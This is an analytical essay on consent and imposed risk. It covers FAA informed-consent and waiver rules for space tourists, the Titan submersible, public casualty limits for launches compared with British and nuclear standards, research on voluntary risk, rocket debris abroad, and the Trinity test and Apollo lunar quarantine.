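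These rules do more for consent than an ordinary waiver does. The passenger learns the risks before she pays, so she can decline without losing her fare. The flight count lets her judge how limited the safety evidence is. But the rules do not clearly require the operator to estimate her chance of dying.

The flight record cannot provide that estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 commercial flights with people on board by May 2025. One of the 36 suborbital flights, a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, killed one crew member and injured another. None of the 15 orbital flights was fatal, but 15 flights are too few to show that the risk is low.

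### How much detail counts as disclosure

In 2025 the FAA published more detailed draft guidance, *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. Comments closed on 20 July 2025, according to the agency's *Commercial Space Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs)* (2025). The guidance apparently remains a draft, because the FAA's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, still did not include it in April 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since operators could comply with the regulations in other ways.

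Under the draft, operators need to describe hazards only at a "general system level". In the FAA's example, an operator that knows of a hazard in an engine's turbo pump should state only that the propulsion system has a hazard, and should describe the risk generically as catastrophic. The operator may answer a passenger's questions at the same level. The FAA wants to protect trade secrets and avoid breaches of export controls, and it worries that technical detail would confuse passengers. That worry is reasonable, because people can understand less from longer consent forms.

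By this standard, though, NASA could have described *Challenger*'s eroded booster seals as a hazard in the propulsion system, a description that fits every rocket. An operator could tell passengers, without revealing any design secret, that a critical part has repeatedly failed to work as intended and that some of its engineers want to delay the flight. The draft allows this much detail but does not require it. The closest it comes is a recommendation to tell passengers if the operator has accepted more risk than its own standards normally permit.

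The draft's rules for counting accidents also leave out useful evidence. An operator can omit development tests done before the vehicle's official verification flights, and later development tests for which it took the vehicle out of service. The national record omits the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, because nobody intended to launch that day. If a crew escapes unhurt from an exploding rocket, the FAA does not count this as a catastrophic failure, although the escape counts as an incident in that vehicle's own record. Consistent rules make it easier to compare operators, but a passenger would probably want to know about a failed development test of the vehicle she was about to board.

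Even specialists poorly understand some of the medical risks of spaceflight. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Space Tourism* reports that researchers have done very little work on how spaceflight affects untrained people. Procido LLP's *FAA's Informed Consent Rules Leave Space Tourists Flying Blind* argues that the present framework falls "dangerously short" of warning passengers adequately. Even without that research, an operator can tell a passenger with a heart condition that most of the evidence comes from healthy professionals.

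The draft is stricter about who can consent. Nobody under 18 can, and the FAA will not accept a parent's consent instead. The operator must also inform passengers itself, not through someone else such as a travel agent, because it has the most complete and current knowledge of the risks.

Its rules on payment are looser. An operator may take a deposit before explaining the risks, provided the passenger can get a full refund if she decides not to consent. If a customer buys seats without naming the passengers, the operator may take full payment and does not have to inform the passengers until the customer identifies them. An employee or competition winner whose sponsor has already paid may feel some pressure to go, and her signed statement that she is there voluntarily would not reveal it.

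Passengers may consent long before launch, and new faults can appear in the meantime. Under the draft, operators "should" tell passengers about material changes in the risk. The FAA reserves "must" for legal requirements and uses "should" for one acceptable way to meet them, so this is mostly a recommendation. An operator that discovered a serious fault the night before launch and kept quiet might break no explicit disclosure rule, but a court could still treat its silence as concealment.

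### The learning period

Congress calls its limit on the FAA's powers a "learning period", meant to let a new industry develop with less regulation. It began in 2004 and was supposed to last eight years. Congress has since postponed the end date eight times, including five times between September 2023 and December 2024, according to the amendments listed in the U.S. Code. The period now ends on 1 January 2028.

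Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice to protect people on board only if it has already caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one. The 2014 SpaceShipTwo accident met this test, but the FAA issued no new rule afterwards, and the accident investigators did not recommend one.

The FAA can still regulate to protect the public, and those rules sometimes help passengers too. For instance, operators must keep the air breathable throughout the cabin. But the regulations in the eCFR require a backup oxygen supply only for the flight crew. The FAA treats the crew as part of the system that keeps the vehicle away from people on the ground, and a passenger who loses consciousness does not endanger them.

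The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) describes the dispute over whether to end the learning period. The RAND Corporation, which the FAA hired to assess the question, advised in 2023 that Congress should let the period expire while the industry kept working on voluntary standards. The FAA told Congress the same year that both it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Critics also argue that repeated extensions have given companies little reason to finish the standards. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called progress on standards for human safety "slow".

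A committee of industry representatives and experts convened by the FAA disagreed in April 2025. It found no "urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry was still at an early stage, and argued that the slow pace of standards matched the industry's slow growth. It also doubted that the FAA had enough money and staff. Payload reported that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic had all asked the Senate in 2023 for more time. The Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Primary Objectives* calls for at least eight more years and for keeping informed consent indefinitely.

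The industry reasonably argues that, with so few flights, nobody knows which designs are safest, and a rule written too early could force every company to copy a poor one. The FAA plans to reduce this danger with performance-based rules, which set the result an operator must achieve and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The committee's point about the industry's youth is a less convincing argument for relying on consent, because a young industry has short flight records and untested vehicles, so its passengers are least able to judge the risk.

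Private spaceflight also relies more on consent than NASA does. NASA decides whether a mission is acceptable before it asks any astronaut to fly. For private passengers, usually only the operator, which also sells the tickets, makes that decision.

Waiting for an accident can hurt the industry too. Some stakeholders warn that a deadly flight could push Congress and the FAA into hasty rules that are worse than ones prepared calmly. Nor would passengers be protected as soon as the learning period ends, because the FAA can't begin to propose broader rules until then. In 2024, the FAA expected final rules to be in effect around April 2028 if Congress did not extend the period beyond January 2025. At the same pace, rules begun in January 2028 would take effect in about 2031.

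### Reciprocal waivers of claims

Space passengers must also give up claims in advance. Under the federal system of reciprocal waivers, the operator, its contractors, the passengers and the US government each agree to bear their own losses and not to sue one another. The Federal Register's *US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024) added passengers to the FAA's general requirements for these waivers, as Congress had directed. The scheme for passengers expires on 30 September 2028 unless Congress renews it.

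The exchange of waivers gives the passenger something, since the operator could not sue her estate for the loss of a rocket. But it is lopsided, because a company can insure its rocket and spread the cost over many flights, while the passenger may lose her life. She also cannot pay more to keep her right to sue. The FAA's older standard forms made an exception for wilful misconduct but not for gross negligence, so they may have given operators more protection than many state courts would allow under a private waiver.

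The learning period and these waivers together weaken both of the usual legal pressures on an operator to take care: safety rules before the flight and lawsuits after it. The operator's reputation still matters, and RAND noted that companies have a strong business incentive to avoid accidents. But that incentive is weaker when customers can't tell a careful operator from a careless one, and disclosures at the "general system level" could look much the same for both.

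Only the people who sign a waiver give up their claims. A resident hit by debris could still sue.

### The *Titan* submersible

*Titan* was a carbon-fibre submersible in which the American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres deep in the North Atlantic. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down. All five people on board died, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

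The other four most likely signed waivers, according to Fortune (2023), although the versions that journalists described came from people who were not on board. OceanGate's waivers were blunt about the danger. Insurance Journal's *Titanic Sub Victims' Families Could Still Sue Despite Liability Waivers* (2023) reports that the one given to a reporter who dived in 2022 mentioned death three times on the first page. He also read out a line describing an experimental vessel that no regulatory body had approved or certified, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Titan submersible raises questions about acceptable risk* (2023). Another customer's form stated that the materials had not been widely used in submersibles. In the wording that TMZ (2023) published, the customer assumed "full responsibility" for the risk of death and promised to cover OceanGate's costs if anyone sued in breach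 of the release.

Customers also signed OceanGate's *2023 Titanic MS Crew Agreement* (2022), which called them "mission specialists". In it they acknowledged the hazards of rolling decks, wet surfaces, cables and cranes. OceanGate might also ask them to visit its premises within 60 days after they paid a deposit, partly to make sure they understood the kind of expedition they were joining. The label "mission specialists" had a legal purpose, because US rules are stricter for vessels that carry paying passengers than for those that carry only crew.

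OceanGate knew much more about the hull than these documents conveyed. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that nobody had tested the hull adequately, and the company fired him. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as *Titan* surfaced from a dive. Sensors on later dives recorded a change in how the hull responded to strain, but OceanGate kept diving. According to PortNews, the US Coast Guard found that the company had not investigated signs of structural trouble from earlier dives and had stored *Titan* between seasons in conditions that probably weakened it.

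The U.S. Coast Guard published its findings in August 2025, in a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). The main causes were OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. Investigators also said that managers suppressed safety concerns. Deliso's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (2025) reported that Rush had received repeated warnings about the danger. The chair of the investigation called the five deaths "preventable" (WBHM, *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*).

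Legal experts told Insurance Journal days after the implosion that the waivers might not protect the company. The Coast Guard's findings strengthened that view, because they support an argument that OceanGate was grossly negligent and that its customers had not accepted the danger that killed them. A customer who reads that she may die in an experimental vessel knows she is taking a serious risk, but not that the hull made a loud bang the previous summer and that nobody found out why. Cardozo's exception for the Flopper fits closely, because the danger was obscure, and it was serious enough for customers to assume that someone was checking the hull.

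OceanGate could reply that it told customers, more frankly than most companies would, that nobody had certified *Titan*. But the same warning would mean something different on a private US spacecraft. None of those has a government safety certificate for passengers, because Congress has not given the FAA the power to issue one. Independent bodies do certify deep submersibles, and OceanGate chose not to have *Titan* certified. A customer could easily have taken the warning as a remark about paperwork for a new technology and not realized that the company had declined an available check.

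The main weakness in the consent of the four people who died with Rush is disclosure. Three were paying customers, and the fourth, Paul-Henri Nargeolet, was on board as OceanGate's expert on the *Titanic*. All four were adults and nobody has shown that OceanGate coerced them, so capacity and voluntariness are lesser concerns. Disclosure also affects what they authorised, since a person who agrees to an experimental dive accepts whatever may go wrong despite proper care, and OceanGate did not take proper care. Nargeolet had made dozens of dives to the wreck and may have known more about *Titan*'s history than the customers did. Assumption of risk depends on what each person knew, so a court could reach different answers for different victims.

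The space rules would have required more of OceanGate, but customers might still not have heard about the bang. The company would have had to list each known hazard, test the vessel before carrying customers, and supply its dive count and mishap record. But operators with current licences must report only certain kinds of mishap to passengers, and a malfunction of a safety-critical system counts only if it caused serious harm or the FAA judged that it posed a high risk of doing so. OceanGate could have described the hazard at the "general system level", as a hazard in the hull, which is true of any submersible. A customer who already knew about the bang could have asked about it, but the draft would have let the company answer in equally general terms.

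A stricter disclosure rule would have helped the customers but not Rush, who knew about the warnings and the bang and still got in. An independent inspection of the hull might have saved all five people aboard.

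## Safety limits for people who never agreed to the risk

A passenger on a private US spacecraft may agree to almost any danger, but the operator may not launch if the danger to people outside exceeds fixed limits. The *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations cap the collective risk to the public at 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. They also cap any one person's chance of becoming a casualty at one in a million. Wilde (2014), who worked at the FAA, explained these limits to a United Nations committee in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, and defined a casualty as anyone who dies or whose injuries require a night in hospital.

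The collective limit alone would not protect a farmer who lived by himself near the launch pad. If he faced a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious injury, he would add only 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the collective risk, half what the rule allows. But his own risk would be fifty times the individual limit, so the operator would have to move him or change the launch.

The rules are looser for "neighboring operations personnel", who do essential work at or beside the launch site but have no part in the launch itself. Each may face a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit for other members of the public. The law in effect places them between passengers and residents. They have not agreed to this particular launch, but they took a job near rockets and have been told when a launch is due.

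A separate rule covers unlikely disasters. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) lets an operator satisfy it by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ casualties on average if it happened. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would then cause 0.01 casualties on average. It adds only 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the collective risk, but the casualties it would cause are ten times the limit. The operator then needs a system that can safely end a flight that goes wrong, or a vehicle with a long enough record of reliability.

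This rule is hard for spacecraft returning to Earth to meet. They cannot avoid flying over people, and blowing up a capsule would only scatter debris. According to the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), proving reliability could take 87,000 flights without a failure, while the FAA had licensed 54 re-entries. The committee, which advises the FAA on launch licensing, asked the agency to exempt all re-entry vehicles from the casualty threshold.

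### Adding up many launches

The FAA's limits apply to each launch separately. If operators made 200 launches a year, each exactly at the collective limit, the expected number of casualties would be

200 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.02 per year,

or one every fifty years. Wilde gave the same figure for worldwide space operations when he defended the limit.

That total grows with the number of flights. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts 507 a year by 2036 (Walsh, *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*). If every operation carried the maximum permitted risk, 507 a year would produce about one casualty every twenty years. A person who stood in the riskiest permitted place for 200 launches in one year would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a casualty. Hardly anyone could be that exposed, but residents near a busy launch site have more reason to care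 about their yearly risk than about their risk from one launch.

The limits for outsiders are still very strict compared with what astronauts accept. NASA's threshold for an Artemis landing mission is a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew, and

(1/30) ÷ (1/1,000,000) ≈ 33,000.

This ratio compares different measures, because NASA counts deaths over a whole mission and the FAA counts deaths and serious injuries from one launch. If the FAA counted only deaths, the gap would be at least as large. Consent is not the only reason for the gap, because an operator can protect residents by choosing a route over the sea but has no similarly easy way to protect astronauts.

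### Limits around factories and nuclear plants

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the highest tolerable risk of death for most workers at 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE treats a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

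The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much stricter goal for reactors. Its general aim, as Wilde quotes it, is that nearby residents bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The NRC quantified this aim in a 1986 policy statement. The average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Americans' risk from other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC set a similar 0.1% goal for deaths from cancer.

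| Regulator | Who is at risk | Highest individual risk | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Any member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 per launch | Death or serious injury |
| FAA | Neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 per launch | Death or serious injury |
| HSE | Worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death |
| HSE | Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death |
| NRC (goal) | Average person within a mile of a reactor | About 1 in 2,000,000 per year | Prompt death from an accident |

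The NRC's goal is 200 times stricter than HSE's ceiling for the public, but the two figures serve different purposes. An activity that exceeds HSE's ceiling normally has to stop or change, and HSE says its ceilings "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the ceiling for workers. Most of the protection under HSE's system comes from the duty to keep reducing risk. The FAA's launch criteria contain no equivalent general duty, so an operator that meets the limits may have little legal reason to reduce risk further.

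Both HSE and the FAA let workers face ten times as much individual risk as the public, which fits the idea that people who have some choice may bear more. HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants fits it less well, because the cost of avoiding a risk can matter more than whether anyone chose it. People who buy a new house beside a plant have more choice than people who already live there, yet HSE advises against most developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its ceiling for the public. HSE is stricter about new housing because refusing permission for houses costs much less than making an existing site safer.

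### Do people accept more risk when they choose it?

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known attempt to measure the difference between chosen and unchosen risks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics show what people accept. He calculated deaths per hour of exposure for voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, and for involuntary exposures, such as the dangers of electric power. He then compared these rates with the benefits, measured in money.

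Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease, about one in a million per hour.

The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on measuring risk per hour. Someone who lives beside a power plant all year is exposed for 219 times as many hours as someone who skis 40 hours a year. If skiing is 1,000 times more dangerous per hour, it is therefore less than five times more dangerous per year. Neither unit is obviously the right one. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that his results were sensitive to how he had handled the data.

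I find a different assumption harder to defend.

People exposed to an involuntary risk may not know about it or may have no way to refuse it. Their exposure is therefore weak evidence that they would agree to the risk, though Starr treated it as evidence of acceptance.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits. They also judged how much safer each activity would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could get and still be acceptable. They then rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded it was.

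The answers undermined Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. Participants thought most of the activities were too risky, and the current risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. The answers gave more support to his idea of a double standard, since participants would accept more risk from beneficial activities, and more from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. But they made similar allowances for risks that were familiar, controllable or well understood. These characteristics tend to go together, so the survey could not show how much voluntariness mattered by itself. After a larger study in 1980, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that people may dislike involuntary hazards mostly because of their other features, such as the potential for catastrophe.

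So the direction of Starr's finding held up, but not his factor of 1,000 or his explanation. Seventy-six politically active Oregonians are also a poor sample of everyone who lives near a hazard.

Research of this kind still influenced the case for launch limits. Wilde listed six "outrage" factors that make the public more concerned about a risk, including lack of control and an unfair division of benefits, and he expected launches to score badly on both. Partly for this reason, he recommended a yearly limit about three times lower than the risk that ordinary aircraft pose to people on the ground, a much smaller factor than Starr's 1,000.

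### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research has detailed rules for volunteers but few for the people around them. The Common Rule protects "human subjects", roughly the people whom researchers study or whose identifiable information or samples they use. A volunteer's partner who catches an infection from her is usually not a subject. The rule sets no numerical limit on the partner's risk and does not require his consent.

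Researchers testing a possible cure for HIV may ask volunteers to stop taking their usual drugs, to find out whether the experimental treatment controls the virus. This pause can make the volunteers infectious again. Doctors in Spain and France have each reported a case of a participant infecting a sexual partner during such a pause. The volunteers had consented to the pause, but they could not consent for their partners. Researchers can reduce the danger by offering partners preventive drugs, though this may require volunteers to reveal that they have HIV.

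Bystanders were also central to a dispute over Zika, a virus that can severely harm a fetus. In 2017 an ethics panel considered a plan to test vaccines by infecting healthy volunteers. It concluded that the study was not yet justified, largely because volunteers might infect sexual partners or, through them, a fetus. Seema Shah and colleagues, who had served on the panel, argued in *Bystander Risk, Social Value, and Ethics of Human Research* (2018) that review boards should minimise such risks and weigh what remains against the study's value to society. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later infected a small number of volunteers under stricter precautions, including a stay in a closed unit.

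A review board can therefore protect bystanders without a fixed limit, but how well it protects them depends on its judgement. A launch operator has less room for judgement because it must meet a numerical limit. But a board that knows who the volunteer's partner is can consider asking for his consent, while a launch operator cannot ask everyone under a flight path.

### What a limit replaces

A limit may protect people's welfare better than consent would, since many people would accept a risk far above one in a million for a small payment. HSE bases its framework partly on the idea that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". If a risk is above such a limit and nobody can reduce it, HSE normally treats it as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Residents therefore do not have to negotiate for this protection, and their neighbours cannot waive it for them.

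A safety limit does not give residents any authority over the risk. Somebody else decided that one in a million was low enough. According to the FAA's advisory committee, the present limits reflect ones that federal launch ranges adopted more than fifteen years ago. Residents could object when the FAA invited public comments in 2019, before it put the limits into its current rules, but they had no power to refuse.

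The committee now wants the FAA to consider higher limits. Its members represented industry, universities, non-profit organisations and others with expertise in launches, and it did not list residents near launch sites as a group. It argued that the limits may be holding back a valuable industry, and that the FAA had made them harder to meet by counting risks to more ships at sea without raising the total allowed. The point about ships is fair, because a limit that covers more people is stricter even if the number stays the same.

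The committee also suggested that better methods of analysis might justify a higher limit. This is less convincing, because better analysis does not show that people should bear more risk. If older methods exaggerated the danger, better ones will produce lower estimates, and more launches will pass under the existing limit.

The FAA had also proposed to the committee a yearly risk "budget" for the whole industry, based on the industry's value to the nation. Some members were interested, but not all agreed. A yearly budget would stop the total risk from growing with every additional launch. Tying the budget to the industry's value is more troubling, because residents could lose protection whenever launches became more profitable or useful to other people.

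Britain's limit on large industrial accidents came from a more political process, but it was not based on consent either. HSE based it on studies of Canvey Island, where people lived beside oil and gas installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements to the site. HSE used that judgment to derive the rule that an accident killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. The islanders had representatives in Parliament, but they were already living with the risk that HSE used to set the standard for everyone else.

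Britain is reconsidering how it applies these limits to nuclear power. In March 2026 the government promised an expert panel, which was due to report by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The government also plans to define in law when the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Experts can say whether a precaution saves many lives for its cost, but how much risk residents should bear for cheaper electricity is not a technical question. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* advises officials to take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis.

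Casualty limits also leave out harms such as damage to wildlife or cultural sites. In July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive environmental laws for launches while keeping its safety requirements (FAA, *LIFTOFF*, 2026). Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, objected that the FAA has no authority to waive the 13 laws. A resident might reasonably care about what these laws protect even if the rocket is very unlikely to hurt her.

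### Rocket debris in other countries

On 19 October 2026 Wardi Tamroni, a worker on an oil palm plantation in Indonesian Borneo, found a burnt aluminium plate up to nine metres long. It had landed in an area where the plantation's workers usually work, about three kilometres from their housing, but they had gone home for the day. Indonesia's research agency said it appeared to come from a Chinese Zhuque-2E rocket, according to The Straits Times' *Near miss* (2026). Tamroni told reporters, "We have to leave it to fate. What else can we do?"

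Five days earlier, someone had reported a metal object about 11 feet across in a Minnesota cornfield. *China Rocket Debris* (David, 2026) reports that it may have come from another Zhuque-2E, which LandSpace, a private Chinese company, had launched in September. MPR News reported in *Chinese rocket could be source of debris found in Minnesota field* (2026) that LandSpace had not confirmed this, and that nobody had explained why the rocket came down over the Midwest when operators usually aim for the ocean. In December 2024, a large piece of metal fell on farmland in the Kenyan village of Mukuku. None of these objects hurt anyone.

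The lack of injuries does not show that the risk was within the American limit. Suppose a rocket stage comes down at random and one car-sized piece survives, endangering anyone within an area of about 10 square metres. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre if the oceans are included, so the expected number of casualties is

16 × 0.00001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴,

which is above the FAA's collective limit. This is a rough estimate that ignores buildings and the rocket's exact orbit. The average person's risk is only about 2 in 100 trillion, far below the individual limit. The danger is almost invisible to any one person, and only a collective limit would give an operator a reason to reduce it.

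A well-known way to reduce the risk from a falling rocket stage is to keep enough fuel to steer it into a remote part of the ocean. Under US rules, an operator that disposes of a stage must either do this or meet the usual risk limits. An uncontrolled descent that the operator could have avoided at reasonable cost is hard to defend as a residual risk.

How much debris reaches the ground is also uncertain. *Metal spheres found in Australia show how little we still know* (David, 2026) quotes an expert who said, after the spheres were found in July 2026, that this was still an area "that we don't completely understand". Wilde's working group had compared nine models of the same re-entry, partly to find out why their results differed. An operator can appear to meet a limit because its model underestimates the risk.

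In *Unnecessary Risks Created by Uncontrolled Rocket Reentries* (2022), Michael Byers and colleagues estimated that abandoned rocket stages were about three times as likely to come down at the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka and Lagos as at those of New York, Beijing and Moscow. They also estimated a roughly 10% chance of at least one casualty over the following decade if practices did not change. The Straits Times reported that the European Space Agency considers the risk to any individual lower than that from lightning, but says it grew considerably between 2019 and 2024.

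Wilde recommended equal limits for people at home and abroad, and voluntary international guidelines to make countries' estimates consistent. Equal limits would be better than caring only about one's own citizens. But the FAA's rules bind only the operators it licenses, so a plantation worker in Borneo depends on Chinese rules for protection from Chinese rockets. He cannot vote in China and probably had no chance to comment on those rules, so he lacks even the limited say that an American resident has over American launches.

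International law does more for bystanders after a space accident than before it. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Only governments can make claims under the convention, so an injured worker in Indonesia would need his government to claim for him or would have to sue in a national court.

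## Decisions by a few to risk a worldwide catastrophe

Falling rocket debris endangers a few people at a time, and a government can claim compensation for anyone injured. Since 1945, small groups of scientists and officials have also had to decide whether to go ahead with projects that might conceivably have killed everyone on Earth. They did so before the first atomic bomb test, before astronauts returned from the Moon and before new particle colliders started up. Each time they judged the danger remote or non-existent, and no catastrophe followed.

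### The Trinity test

During the Second World War, physicists designing the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, took the possibility very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as later writing that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

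Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a report that Inside Science dates to 1946, the year after the test. Project leaders had relied on earlier versions. The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, most of which passes through the air without warming it. They assumed dangerous values for quantities they were unsure of, and still found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. The bomb also could not have heated enough air, because heating the smallest ball of air that could keep the reaction going would have required the fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The Trinity device contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

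The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found this argument convincing, but noted that Konopinski and his colleagues allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The United States had already exploded three atomic bombs by 1946, so the three physicists may have been thinking mainly of the much larger hydrogen bomb.

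The best-known estimate of the danger comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and the figure came out slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated this number, since the report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

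As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably said something like what Buck reported. If so, the figure is good evidence of how much danger Compton would accept, but little evidence of how great the danger was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing all of them amounts to 6,900 deaths on average. Compton's comparison with Nazi rule had also lost its force by the test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May. The "Compton constant" that researchers have proposed for AI is named after him.

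The project was secret, so the public knew nothing about the question and could not object. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, could have stopped the test, and so could his superiors up to President Truman.

### Fallout in New Mexico

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but it spread radioactive fallout over people living nearby. The Army had monitors in the area and a plan to evacuate residents if radiation rose too high, but it neither warned nor evacuated anyone. Afterwards it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused up to several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid.

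Unlike the danger to the atmosphere, this one was local and fairly well understood. Officials could have reduced it by telling people to leave, or at least to stay indoors and avoid contaminated water and milk, but they put secrecy first.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 for people made ill by nuclear testing and uranium work, but left out New Mexico residents downwind of the Trinity test. It added them in 2025, eighty years after the test. Kamerick (2026) wrote in *'First We Bombed New Mexico' tells the story of Trinity Test downwinders* that a documentary about them probably helped. Eligible victims can now receive $100,000. Sisk (2026) reported in *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families* that swindlers were already pursuing the money.

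In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed law. Since July 2025 it had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000. These totals cover the whole country and include uranium workers and people exposed to other tests. Nearly 50,000 claims were still pending in October (WBAP, *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M*, 2026). A bill to extend the scheme further has been before Congress since August (Obee, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, 2026).

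A senior official at the Justice Department called the payments "partial restitution" to people who bore a higher risk of disease for the sake of national security. That fairly describes what happened in 1945, except that nobody asked the residents whether they would accept the risk.

### The Apollo lunar quarantine

The crew of Apollo 11 had volunteered to face whatever was on the Moon, but anything harmful they brought back might have spread to people who had not. Carl Sagan, then a little-known young scientist, warned in 1962 that lunar microbes could multiply explosively on Earth. The National Academy of Sciences urged NASA to quarantine returning astronauts, although most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless.

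*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes how NASA presented the danger when it asked Congress for money to build a quarantine laboratory in Houston. In March 1966 George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, put the chance of bringing back something deadly at "one in a hundred million". Later that year, when still nobody had examined any lunar material, he told another hearing that it was one in a billion.

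NASA shared responsibility for the quarantine with a committee that included the Public Health Service and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior. In theory the health officials could refuse to let the astronauts back into the country. But in August 1967 the agencies agreed to take no action that might affect the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was a member, so it could veto any such action.

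The plan was to keep the crew, their capsule and the rocks isolated from the time they left the Moon:

- The astronauts would vacuum up lunar dust on the way home, while filters cleaned the cabin air.
- After splashdown, Navy swimmers would pass them isolation suits and disinfect the hatch.
- A helicopter would take them to a sealed trailer on an aircraft carrier, and the trailer would travel to Houston with the crew inside.
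- They would stay in quarantine until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar dust, while scientists tested the samples for anything harmful.

Technicians at the laboratory had to agree in writing that they would not try to break out of quarantine and that their relatives would not claim their bodies if they died.

The quarantine plan had an obvious gap, because the capsule vented cabin air during the descent and the crew opened the hatch at sea. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, said this made the rest of the quarantine pointless. The committee wanted the Navy to lift the capsule out of the water unopened, with filters on its vents. NASA replied that the capsule was too heavy to lift safely with the crew inside, and that filters would make it dangerously hot and short of fresh air within about twelve minutes. David Sencer, the committee's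 chairman, protested in writing in April 1969 and then accepted NASA's plan.

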